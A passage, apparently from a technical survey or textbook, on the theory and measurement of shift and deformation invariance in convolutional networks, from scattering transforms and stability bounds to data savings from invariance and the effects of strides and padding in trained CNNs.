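King and colleagues' bound concerns small affine transformations, in which a single matrix moves the whole image. Most variation in images is less regular. Two people's handwritten 8s differ in the size of each loop and the distance between the loops. A cat's back bends while its head stays still, and a step to one side shifts near objects further than distant ones. These changes are roughly smooth warps that move different parts of the image by different amounts. (A change of viewpoint also uncovers hidden surfaces, which no warp can produce.)

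### The stability inequality

Let $\tau(x)$ be the displacement at position $x$. The warped image is

$$[L_\tau f](x) = f(x-\tau(x)).$$

If $\tau$ is constant, the warp is a shift. The gradient $\nabla\tau$ measures how quickly the displacement changes from place to place. Suppose the upper loop of an 8 moves two pixels to the right and the lower loop, 15 pixels below, moves one pixel to the left. The displacement then changes by 3 pixels over a distance of 15 pixels, so the average gradient is 0.2.

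Full invariance to such warps would be a mistake. As Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out, a warp can turn a 1 into a 7. They ask instead that a small warp have a small effect. A representation $\Phi$, meaning the list of features a network computes, is stable if

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau f)-\Phi(f)\| \le C\,\|f\|\,\sup_x|\nabla\tau(x)|$$

for every image $f$ and every small warp, with one constant $C$. A shift has zero gradient, so a stable representation is exactly invariant to shifts. The original definition, by Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, adds a term for the second derivatives of $\tau$.

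### Why the Fourier modulus is unstable

Shift invariance alone does not guarantee stability. The Fourier transform $\hat f(\omega)$ gives the strength and phase of the wave with frequency $\omega$ in a signal. Shifting the signal by $c$ multiplies $\hat f(\omega)$ by $e^{-ic\omega}$, which changes only the phase, so the modulus $|\hat f(\omega)|$ is exactly shift invariant.

Mallat tests the Fourier modulus on a wave inside a smooth envelope, $f(x) = e^{i\xi x}\theta(x)$. Stretching the signal slightly, to $f((1-s)x)$, gives a warp with gradient $s$ and moves the signal's frequency from $\xi$ to $(1-s)\xi$. The modulus then changes by an amount of order $s\,|\xi|\,\|f\|$. Since $\xi$ can be arbitrarily large, no constant $C$ bounds the change by $C\,s\,\|f\|$ for all signals.

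For example, a 1% stretch of a sinusoid with a Gaussian envelope changes its Fourier modulus by an amount that depends on the sinusoid's frequency. If the envelope has a standard deviation of 50 pixels and the frequency is 0.1 radians per pixel, the modulus changes by about 4% of its norm. At 3 radians per pixel, it changes by about 93%, because the stretch moves the spectral peak by 0.03 radians per pixel, which is 1.5 times the peak's standard deviation of 0.02.

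Aligning each image to an anchor point, such as the place where some filter responds most strongly, has the same weakness as using the Fourier modulus. Bruna and Mallat prove that the distance between two aligned images is at least a constant times the distance between their Fourier moduli.

### The scattering transform

Mallat's scattering transform replaces the endless waves of the Fourier transform with wavelets, which are short waves that fade out on both sides. Stretching and rotating one wavelet produces the whole set, so a wavelet with a high frequency is narrow in space and responds to a wide band of frequencies. A 1% stretch moves every frequency by 1%, which is a small fraction of the corresponding wavelet's band whether the frequency is high or low.

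Wavelet responses still move when the image moves. Averaging them over all positions would remove this dependence, but the average is always zero, as it is for an edge filter. The transform therefore takes the modulus of each response before averaging. Bruna and Mallat justify this choice by showing that, under a mild smoothness condition, a nonlinear step that commutes with warps must act on each position separately. If the step also preserves norms and never increases distances, it must be the modulus, up to a constant phase.

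Averaging discards fine detail, so the transform applies wavelets again to recover some of it. For two wavelets $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, the output is

$$\big|\,|f\star\psi_1|\star\psi_2\,\big|\star\phi_J,$$

where $\star$ is convolution and $\phi_J$ averages over a window about $2^J$ pixels wide. Suppose a signal contains waves at 1.0 and 1.2 radians per pixel, both within the band of $\psi_1$. The first modulus then rises and falls at the difference, 0.2. An average would lose this beat, but a lower-frequency wavelet $\psi_2$ detects it.

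For a transform that applies fewer than $m$ wavelets in succession, Mallat proves that

$$\|S_JL_\tau f - S_Jf\| \le C\,m\,\|f\|\,\big(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty+\|H\tau\|_\infty\big),$$

leaving out a logarithmic factor on the middle term. Here $\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest displacement, $H\tau$ contains the second derivatives, and the gradient must be at most 1/2. The first term is the price of averaging over a limited window. A displacement of 4 pixels contributes 4/64 with a 64-pixel window.

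Mallat proves that, for suitable wavelets, the complete transform has the same norm as the image, which rules out the trivial case of a network that always outputs zero. For photographs from the Caltech-101 collection, about 99% of the squared norm lies in outputs that use at most three wavelets in succession, so a shallow network is enough in practice.

### Digits and textures

Bruna and Mallat used two layers of wavelets in six directions and learned only the final classifier. They tried two classifiers. One used principal component analysis (PCA) to describe each class by its average and main directions of variation. The other, a support vector machine (SVM), learned boundaries between the classes. The table compares their test errors on MNIST with that of a learned CNN.

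| Training digits | Scattering with PCA | Scattering with SVM | Learned CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 7.18% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.21% |
| 5,000 | 1.03% | 1.4% | 1.52% |
| 10,000 | 0.88% | 1.0% | 0.85% |
| 60,000 | 0.7% | 0.43% | 0.53% |

Fixed filters help most when data are scarce, as expected if the CNN has to learn from examples what is already built into the wavelets. With all 60,000 digits, the SVM and the CNN differ by ten errors on 10,000 test images, too few to show which is better. On randomly rotated digits, scattering had an error of 4.4%, compared with 8.8% for a CNN. On photographs of 61 materials, scattering had an error of 0.2%, compared with 1% for a classifier based on the Fourier spectrum.

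The window that performed best on validation data was 8 pixels for digits, about the largest displacement within a class, and the full image width for textures. A wider window gives more shift invariance, but it also brings the representations of different images closer together.

### General filters and depth

Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, extend the theory to almost any filters, including learned ones, and to ReLU and other common nonlinear functions. Each layer may also reduce the resolution by a pooling factor $S_k$, through averaging or subsampling but not max-pooling. If no layer increases distances, shifting the image by $t$ changes the features of layer $m$ by at most

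$$\frac{2\pi K\,|t|}{S_1S_2\cdots S_m}\,\|f\|,$$

where $K$ depends on the filters that produce the output. With a pooling factor of 2 in each of five layers, the bound is 32 times smaller than without pooling, and an 8-pixel shift moves the feature maps by only a quarter of a unit. Invariance therefore grows with depth, whereas in Mallat's theorem it depends on the window. Without pooling, the features simply move with the image, however deep the network is. The model treats subsampling as shrinking a continuous map, so it leaves out aliasing.

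Wiatowski and Bölcskei's result on warps is much weaker. For an image $f$ with no frequency above $R$, a warp with displacement $\tau$ changes the features by at most $C R\,\|\tau\|_\infty\|f\|$. The proof first shows that the warp changes such an image only slightly, and then that the network does not increase the difference. The same argument works for any map that never increases distances, even one that returns the image unchanged, so the result shows no benefit from convolution. The bound also depends on the displacement rather than its gradient, and Wiatowski and Bölcskei acknowledge that it is effectively void for images with a large range of frequencies, such as many natural images.

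*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016) extends the warp bound to images made of smooth regions with sharp edges. Moving a sharp edge by a small distance $\delta$ changes a strip of width $\delta$, so the distance between the two images grows as $\sqrt\delta$. Reducing the displacement a hundredfold reduces this distance only tenfold. In *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016), Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues prove related bounds for sampled signals.

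### A norm for both stability and generalisation

None of these theorems concerns test error. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, connect the two subjects with a representation $\Phi$ that contains no learned weights. Each layer takes small patches, maps them into a larger space by means of a kernel (a similarity measure), and blurs the result with a Gaussian. With $m$ layers, they prove that

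$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\| \le \Big(C_1(1+m)\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty+\frac{C_2}{\sigma_m}\|\tau\|_\infty\Big)\|x\|,$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the width of the last blur. The proof measures how much it matters whether one warps the image before or after each layer's operations. The order makes no difference for a shift, and for a warp the error is proportional to the gradient. Adding up the errors gives the factor $1+m$.

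The stability bound favours many layers of small filters, the usual design of modern CNNs, even though depth seems to harm stability. For images, $C_1$ grows as the cube of the patch width $\kappa$, measured relative to the resolution of the previous layer. A network with smaller patches needs more layers to reach a given final blur, but the number of layers is proportional only to $1/\ln\kappa$. The product of $C_1$ and the number of layers therefore grows roughly as $\kappa^3/\ln\kappa$, which is about seven times larger for patches of width 7 than of width 3.

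The learned weights enter through a function $f(x) = \langle f,\Phi(x)\rangle$. Bietti and Mairal show that certain CNNs with smooth activation functions have this form, so that

$$|f(L_\tau x)-f(x)| \le \|f\|\,\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|.$$

The same norm $\|f\|$ appears in a bound on the true error $e(f)$. For a margin $\gamma$ and $n$ training examples,

$$e(f) \le \hat e_\gamma(f) + O\left(\frac{\|f\|\,B}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

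where $B$ is the root mean square of $\|\Phi(x)\|$ over the training images. A small norm therefore guarantees both stable predictions and a small generalisation gap.

Suppose instead that an image and a slightly warped copy have opposite labels. To give them scores of $+\gamma$ and $-\gamma$, the function must have a norm of at least $2\gamma/\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|$. Halving the distance between the two representations doubles this minimum, so keeping the error bound the same takes four times as many examples. On this account, convolutional structure helps when small warps preserve the label.

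Bietti and Mairal warn that ordinary training may not keep the norm small, and that the resulting bounds may not fully explain how well CNNs generalise. Their theory shows how stability could reduce the data needed, but experiments are needed to establish whether trained networks are stable.

### Pooling in trained networks

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) measured how random warps of an image change the output of every layer in networks based on VGG. For ImageNet, they moved each point of a 5 by 5 grid by up to 10 pixels in each direction and interpolated smoothly between the points. They divided the resulting change in a layer's output by the median distance between that layer's outputs for two random images.

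Before training, networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to warps than networks without it. Training made the max-pooling networks more sensitive, and both kinds ended with nearly the same pattern of sensitivity across layers. Pooling had therefore made the untrained networks too stable for the task. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar across five ways of reducing resolution. These findings do not contradict Wiatowski and Bölcskei, who count subsampling as pooling, because the networks without max-pooling still reduced their resolution.

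Networks without pooling can become stable by learning smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar. A smooth filter acts much like a blur followed by a coarser filter. When Ruderman and colleagues blurred the random starting filters, the untrained networks became more stable. In artificial tasks where each class consisted of warped copies of one digit, stronger warps led to smoother learned filters. On real images, different architectures learned similarly smooth filters, but when the labels were random, smoothness depended largely on how the network reduced resolution.

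### Warps compared with noise

In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) found that stability to warps does not correlate strongly with test error. They then divided a network's response to typical warps by its response to generic changes of the image, such as noise. This ratio, $R_f$, stays the same when both responses change by the same factor.

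The ratio is about 1 before training and falls by several powers of ten in the best architectures. For 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was approximately

$$0.2\sqrt{R_f}.$$

At $R_f = 0.01$, the formula gives an error of 2%, and a fourfold fall in $R_f$ goes with half the error. The formula applies only to trained networks. For an untrained network, it would give an error of about 20%, when the actual error is 90%. It also describes only a correlation, so better features could lower both $R_f$ and the error without either causing the other.

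Both parts of the ratio change during training. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) report in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* that sensitivity to warps falls from layer to layer in trained networks but not in untrained ones. Networks that lose more of this sensitivity perform better, and they also gain more sensitivity to white noise. This remains true when the training images contain noise. These findings count against the view that good networks respond weakly to every small change in the input.

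Tomasini and colleagues trace the loss of spatial information to spatial pooling, which combines nearby positions, and channel pooling, which combines different feature maps. Both can arise from learned weights, even in a network with no pooling layers. To study spatial pooling, they built a simple scale-detection task that reproduces their observations, and calculated how sensitivity to warps and noise changes with depth.

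These findings may be compatible with the rise in sensitivity that Ruderman and colleagues saw in pooled networks. Ruderman and colleagues measured sensitivity to warps relative to the distance between random images, while Petrini and colleagues measured it relative to generic noise. If a network's response to noise grows faster than its response to warps, its sensitivity can rise on the first measure and fall on the second.

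### Fixed and learned filters

Bruna and Mallat acknowledge that wavelets are not enough for image collections such as Caltech-101 and Pascal, whose classes vary in ways that no finite group of transformations approximates. A chair, for example, can have four legs or a single pedestal, and no small warp turns one into the other. Learned filters can adapt to these differences, which is why CNNs do better on complex photographs, but the guarantees for learned filters are weaker. For networks with ReLU units and Gaussian pooling, Bietti and Mairal's stability bound contains the product of the layers' spectral norms, the same quantity that makes many generalisation bounds vacuous. Unlike Bietti and Mairal's norm $\|f\|$, this product does not give a generalisation bound by itself.

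Bruna and Mallat propose using scattering for the first two layers and learning the rest. Mallat's theorem would then limit how much a warp changes the input to the learned layers, but those layers could still amplify the change.

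## How much data invariance saves

Invariance theorems do not involve labels, so they cannot guarantee a lower test error. To get that guarantee, theorists also assume that the correct output is invariant and that transformed inputs are as likely as the originals. They can then calculate how much error an invariant model avoids and how many training examples it saves.

### Averaging over a group

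Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, object that capacity bounds cannot show that invariance helps on a particular task. A lower VC dimension implies only that the invariant model does better on some distribution, and SGD might find nearly invariant predictors anyway. They instead compare any predictor $f$ with its average over a compact group,

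$$\bar f(x) = \int f(gx)\,d\mu(g),$$

where $\mu$ is the Haar measure scaled to a total of 1.

Write $f = \bar f + f^\perp$. The remainder $f^\perp$ averages to zero over the transformed copies of any input, whereas $\bar f$ and the invariant target $f^*$ are constant over those copies. The product of $f^\perp$ and $f^*-\bar f$ therefore also averages to zero, so the squared errors add up:

$$\mathbb E\,(f^*-f)^2 = \mathbb E\,(f^*-\bar f)^2 + \mathbb E\,(f^\perp)^2.$$

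Averaging the predictor removes the last term and adds no error.

For example, the target $x_1+x_2$ does not change when the two inputs swap places. If training finds $1.3x_1+0.9x_2$, averaging it with its swapped version, $0.9x_1+1.3x_2$, gives $1.1x_1+1.1x_2$, and the remainder is $0.2x_1-0.2x_2$. For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error from 0.10 to 0.02.

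Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the exact gain for linear regression. With $d$ independent Gaussian inputs and $n > d+1$ examples, averaging the least-squares solution lowers its expected error by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{a}{n-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $a$ is the dimension of the space of linear functions that average to zero. Before averaging, noise adds $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ to the error, so averaging removes a fraction $a/d$ of this excess.

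A linear function of a 32 by 32 grey image has 1,024 weights. Quarter turns divide the pixels into 256 sets of four, and an invariant function must give all four pixels in a set the same weight. That leaves 256 free weights, so the excess error falls by a factor of 4. The 1,024 cyclic shifts can move any pixel to any other, so only one free weight remains and the excess error falls by a factor of 1,024. The factor equals the size of the group in both cases, but not in general. For example, reversing the sign of a single pixel generates a group with two members, but invariance to it removes only one of the 1,024 weights.

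### From linear functions to kernels

A linear function that is invariant to shifts depends only on total brightness, so recognising objects requires nonlinear functions. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, study kernel regression for groups that rearrange pixels. They replace an ordinary kernel $K$ by its average,

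$$K_G(x,x') = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} K(gx,x'),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of members. The learner can then produce only invariant functions. It can still approximate an invariant target as well as before, but it has fewer ways to fit noise.

To measure the saving, Bietti and colleagues sort functions by polynomial degree and calculate what fraction of the dimensions at each degree is invariant. This fraction is an average with one term for each member of the group. The identity always contributes 1, and every other member's contribution shrinks towards zero as the degree rises. The invariant fraction therefore approaches $1/|G|$, so with enough data, invariance reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of $|G|$.

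How much this lowers the error depends on how quickly the error falls with $n$. The table applies the full factor to 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Bietti and colleagues obtain the slow rate, $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, if the target is known only to have bounded slopes.

| Group | Members | 50,000 images are worth | Fall in error at rate $n^{-1/3}$ | Fall in error at rate $n^{-2/1025}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
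| Quarter turns | 4 | 200,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| Cyclic shifts | 1,024 | 51.2 million | 90% | 1.3% |

At the slow rate, even a thousandfold increase in data hardly reduces the error. Bietti and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no method can improve on this rate in the limit of large samples, so invariance to a finite group does not remove the curse of dimensionality.

Continuous groups can improve the rate itself. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, treat all transformed copies of an input as a single point. If the resulting space has dimension $D$ and volume $V$, and $s$ measures the smoothness of the target, the best achievable error is proportional to

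$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2V}{n}\right)^{s/(s+D/2)}.$$

A finite group divides $V$ by $|G|$ and leaves $D$ unchanged, while a continuous group can lower $D$. For example, a function on a globe that is invariant to rotation about the axis depends only on latitude, so $D$ falls from 2 to 1. With $s=2$, this raises the exponent from 2/3 to 4/5, and the saving keeps growing with $n$.

For high-dimensional data, the change in the exponent is usually small. A cloud of $m$ points in space has $3m$ coordinates, and invariance to shifts and rotations removes six of them. With 1,000 points, $D$ falls only from 3,000 to 2,994.

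### When the saving is smaller

Invariance saves the full factor of $|G|$ only when $n is large enough. With less data, kernel regression mostly learns functions of low degree, and a larger share of these may be invariant. Suppose we divide 1,024 pixels into 16 blocks of 64 and allow a separate cyclic shift in each block. This group has $64^{16}$ members, about $8\times10^{28}$. But the space of linear functions has 1,024 dimensions, and 16 of them are invariant, one for the sum of each block, so the saving at this degree is only a factor of 64. In simulations with 12 inputs, Bietti and colleagues found that the benefit appeared later for blocks of two than for blocks of six, although blocks of two give the larger group.

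Bietti and colleagues also model small warps as rearrangements of a ring of $d$ pixels that roughly preserve distances. There are at least about $1.7^d$ such rearrangements, compared with $d$ shifts, and the saving in data can grow exponentially with $d$. This suggests that stability to deformations could save far more data than shift invariance. However, the rearrangements are a crude model of a smooth warp, because they shuffle individual pixels and can move neighbours up to three places apart.

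Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, study images with many pixels and more realistic amounts of data. To learn a shift-invariant polynomial of degree $\ell$ on images with $d$ pixels, an ordinary kernel needs more than about $d^\ell$ examples, and an invariant kernel needs more than about $d^{\ell-1}$. A sum of products of neighbouring pixels has degree 2, so with $d=1{,}024$ the ordinary kernel needs more than about a million examples and the invariant kernel more than about a thousand. The saving is also a factor of $d$ for smooth signals that can shift by any fraction of a pixel, even though there are infinitely many such shifts.

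They tested the prediction on MNIST digits after applying a random cyclic shift to each one. The invariant kernel needed far fewer examples to reach the same error. When they kept more of the images' frequencies, the estimated saving grew and then levelled off. They expected this because images vary mainly in their low frequencies, so their effective dimension is smaller than the number of pixels.

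Mei and colleagues also found that averaging the predictions of an ordinary kernel after training barely improves them. This is consistent with Elesedy and Zaidi's identity. With between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$ examples, the ordinary kernel learns the part of the target up to degree $\ell$ almost perfectly and almost none of the rest. Its error comes from the part it has not learned, so averaging removes little of it. An invariant kernel can learn degree $\ell+1$ as well from the same examples. The term $\mathbb E(f^\perp)^2$ is therefore only part of what invariance can save.

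### Labels without the symmetry

If the target is not invariant, it has a remainder $f^{*\perp}$ that no invariant predictor can reproduce. The expected squared error of an invariant predictor is therefore at least $\mathbb E(f^{*\perp})^2$, however many examples it is trained on. For example, a predictor that is invariant to half turns confuses 6s with 9s.

Imposing a symmetry that the target function lacks can still reduce error when data are scarce. In the linear regression example, averaging over quarter turns lowers the error due to noise by $768\,\sigma^2/(n-1{,}025)$ but adds $\mathbb E(f^{*\perp})^2$. If $\sigma^2=1$ and the added error is 0.1, averaging increases the total error once there are more than about 8,700 examples.

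Building a symmetry into a network can cause errors if the labels lack that symmetry, but it need not if only the distribution of images lacks it. An upside-down car is rare in CIFAR-10 but is still a car, so a network that ignores orientation can still classify it correctly. The theorems overstate the saving in such cases, though, because the labels of images that hardly ever occur are of little use to the network.

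### Symmetry and computation

Even when the symmetry is right, gradient descent may be unable to find the target. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, analyse algorithms that learn about labels only through queries, each of which returns the approximate correlation between the labels and a function that the algorithm chooses. Gradient descent on the squared loss is one such algorithm, since its gradient depends on the labels only through these correlations.

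For Gaussian inputs, Kiani and colleagues construct a class of targets that CNNs with one convolutional layer can represent, but that an algorithm of this kind needs either exponentially many queries or extremely precise answers to learn. In a related result for functions of $d$ bits, learning an arbitrary yes-or-no function that is invariant to cyclic shifts takes on the order of $2^d/d$ queries. For 100 bits, the symmetry reduces the number of queries from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{28}$, which is still too many to be practical.

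They also trained a CNN on 500 examples of such a target with 50 inputs, and it fitted the training data but failed on new data. The small training set may be partly responsible, so this is weaker evidence than the theorem. The targets are worst cases, and nothing suggests that photographs resemble them. Still, the result shows that invariance alone can't explain why training succeeds, so a full explanation must also use some other property of images.

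### Weight sharing without equivariance

Sharing weights also limits a network's capacity, whether or not the sharing matches a symmetry. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, separate these effects. For a group convolutional network $h$ with one hidden layer, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \frac{2BM_1M_2}{\sqrt n} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

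where $L$ and $\hat L$ are the expected and training losses, $B$ limits the length of an input, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ limit the norms of the output weights and the filters.

The group's size cancels out. For example, average pooling over 1,024 shifts divides the norm of the output weights by $\sqrt{1{,}024}=32$, but the full matrix of the convolutional layer contains 1,024 copies of every filter, which multiplies its norm by 32.

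Some non-equivariant weight-sharing schemes give similar bounds, and small filters lower the bound further. Symmetry can still matter because the bound also contains the training loss. A network whose weight sharing does not suit the task may fit the data badly or need much larger weights.

### Learning the symmetry from augmented data

A network can also learn a symmetry from transformed copies of its training images. For kernel regression and a finite group, training on every transformed copy gives exactly the same predictor as using an invariant kernel, according to a 2019 result that Mei and colleagues cite. Training on the copies takes more computation, because applying 1,024 shifts to each of 50,000 images produces 51.2 million training examples.

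For neural networks, the equivalence holds only on average. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) describes earlier proofs that an infinite ensemble of networks trained on fully augmented data is exactly equivariant. A single network from the ensemble is only approximately equivariant. The paper shows that averaging the weights from several points near the end of one training run recovers some of the ensemble's equivariance with much less computation.

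In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections in space. Both were trained to predict how rigid objects move and collide. At a fixed amount of computation, the equivariant model did much better with small data sets. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary model trained for thousands of passes over the same data.

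With practically unlimited data, each example appears only once and augmentation makes no difference. The equivariant model still had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every level of computation tested. For a budget of $C$ arithmetic operations, the best losses were approximately

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

By the first formula, the ordinary model needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The fitted curves would meet near $10^{27}$ operations, far beyond the tested range of $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$, and the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves may never meet. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, but ordinary transformers may run more efficiently on real hardware.

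Results from other fields are mixed. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, chose a non-equivariant design with augmentation. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), on models of the forces between atoms, reports that more strongly equivariant models improve faster with scale. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), which models turbulence too fine for a simulation's grid, an equivariant CNN did better than one trained with augmentation at every data size. But among models that used information from only one point, the one built on rotational symmetry did worse than the ordinary ones.

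These tasks have exact physical symmetries. In photographs, the symmetry is approximate and augmentation takes little compute. Augmentation removed most of the advantage that Cohen and Welling's ResNet-44 gained from having rotation and reflection symmetry built in.

### The share of the convolutional advantage

Neyshabur's test accuracies on CIFAR-10 give a rough estimate of how much of the CNN's advantage invariance explains. If the error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, locality lowered the error in the deep layout as much as having about 18 times as much data would have, and weight sharing as much as having about 2.5 times as much. In the shallow layout, where the fully connected network trained better, the factors are about 3.5 and 1.3. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate, but at that rate the full factor of 1,024 would have lowered the deep locally connected network's error from 13.9%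 to 1.4%.

The shortfall probably has several causes. Neyshabur's networks end in fully connected layers, so sharing weights makes the earlier layers equivariant without making the predictions invariant. Photographers also tend to centre their subjects, so the test images contain few of the 1,024 possible shifts. And neighbouring pixels are correlated, which lowers the effective dimension. Shift invariance therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the CNN's advantage over a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, and locality for more.

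## How invariant trained convolutional networks are

A 1,024-fold data saving requires a network that gives the same answer for all 1,024 cyclic shifts of a 32 by 32 image. Convolution followed by a maximum or mean over all positions would achieve this, but most CNNs also use strides and padding, which break the symmetry.

### Strides and aliasing

In the cyclic example at the start, the convolution's output was (0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0) for the original signal and (0, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0) for the shifted one. The maximum was 3 both times. A layer with stride 2 keeps only the first, third and fifth entries. That leaves (0, 3, 0) for the original, with a maximum of 3, and (0, 1, 2) for the shifted signal, with a maximum of 2. If the signal shifts by two places, the layer keeps (0, 0, 3), and the maximum is 3 again.

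A single stride of 2 therefore preserves invariance only for shifts by an even number of pixels. Richard Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, points out that each further layer with stride 2 doubles the number that the shift must be a multiple of. A VGG network has five such layers, so its architecture guarantees the same output only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. On a 32 by 32 image, the only cyclic shift that meets this condition is the one that leaves the image unchanged.

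The underlying problem is aliasing. A row of 16 samples can represent waves of up to 8 cycles, and any faster wave looks like a slower one. Suppose a feature map 32 pixels wide contains a wave of 12 cycles. After a stride of 2, the remaining 16 samples show a wave of 4 cycles. If the original wave moves one pixel to the right, the slower wave moves three pixels to the left. Wheels in films seem to turn backwards for the same reason. The standard remedy is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes waves too fast to represent.

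Nonlinear functions cause aliasing too, even without a stride. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and the sharp corner of a ReLU adds arbitrarily high frequencies. This aliasing matters when an image shifts by a fraction of a pixel, as it usually does when a camera moves.

### Position from the borders

Zero padding lets a network detect where an object is. For example, a filter with weights (0, 0, 1) gives each position the value of its right-hand neighbour. If the only bright pixel is at the far right of the image, its value moves one place to the left, and the maximum of the output is 1. If the bright pixel is at the far left, its value moves outside the image and is lost, so the maximum is 0.

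Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested how far from the image border a network can still detect position. They shrank ImageNet photographs, placed each one in the top-left and bottom-right corners of a black square, and trained networks to tell the two corners apart. A ResNet-18 could still do so with an added black border 128 pixels wide. That is wider than the distance from any point in a standard 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet input to its nearest edge, which is at most 112 pixels. Filters trained on ImageNet classification also carried position information further from the border than random filters did.

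Networks use position when it helps them fit the training data. In another test, a network with zero padding had to tell whether a red block was left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. The network scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement, but 8.4% when the classes swapped heights. It had mostly learned the height of the blocks instead of their left-right order.

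Kayhan and van Gemert's remedy is to pad the image widely enough for every weight in the filter to pass over every pixel. The network then scored 89.7% on both test sets. On ImageNet with only 50 training images per class, wider padding raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the full training set it made little difference. This is direct evidence that a network with less access to position can need less data. Training with the wider padding took 15% longer. Kayhan and van Gemert add that position is sometimes useful, because the sky, for example, is usually at the top of a photograph.

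### How often predictions change

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss, 2018) found that shifting an image by one pixel can change a trained CNN's prediction with a probability of 30%, according to *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020). Azulay and Weiss also found that training on shifted copies makes a network more stable mainly on images like those in the training set. Photographers' habits probably contribute to this sensitivity. If most subjects are near the centre, a network can do well in training without learning to respond the same way across the whole image.

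Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of an image. Consistency was 89.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 88.1% for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies. The VGG network's accuracy fell by less than its consistency might suggest, from 91.6% on the original test images to 87.4% on randomly shifted ones. Some label changes replace one wrong answer with another, and some correct a mistake.

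In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested each image under 775 combinations of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. In the worst-case columns, a network gets credit for an image only if it classifies every version correctly.

| Data | Unchanged images | Random shift and rotation | Worst shift and rotation | Worst shift alone | Worst shift and rotation, after augmentation |
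|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 89.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 66.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% | 32.9% |

An ordinary CNN has no built-in tolerance of rotation, so shifts alone are a fairer test of convolution. Random shifts lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Choosing the worst of 25 shifts for each image lowered it by 26 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. A typical shift therefore does little harm, but many images have at least one shift that causes the network to misclassify them.

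Some of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 may come from pushing part of the object out of the frame. When Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on images with a wide black border, which keeps the whole object visible, accuracy under the worst shift was 83.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy with the same kind of border was only 28.0%, so lost content can't be the main cause there.

Augmentation with random shifts and rotations greatly improved worst-case accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it barely improved worst-case accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 76.0% to 66.0%. A stronger method draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on unchanged images, but training took about six times as long.

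One of their MNIST networks was trained to resist small changes in pixel values. Its accuracy under the worst shift and rotation was 1.2%, lower than the ordinary network's 26.0%. As the striped-image example suggested, a network can resist small pixel changes without tolerating shifts and rotations.

How much transformation a network tolerates also depends on the object. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that AlexNet and a ResNet kept their predictions up to a strength of transformation that differed between classes. Rotation barely affected the predictions for oranges.

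### Blurring before sampling

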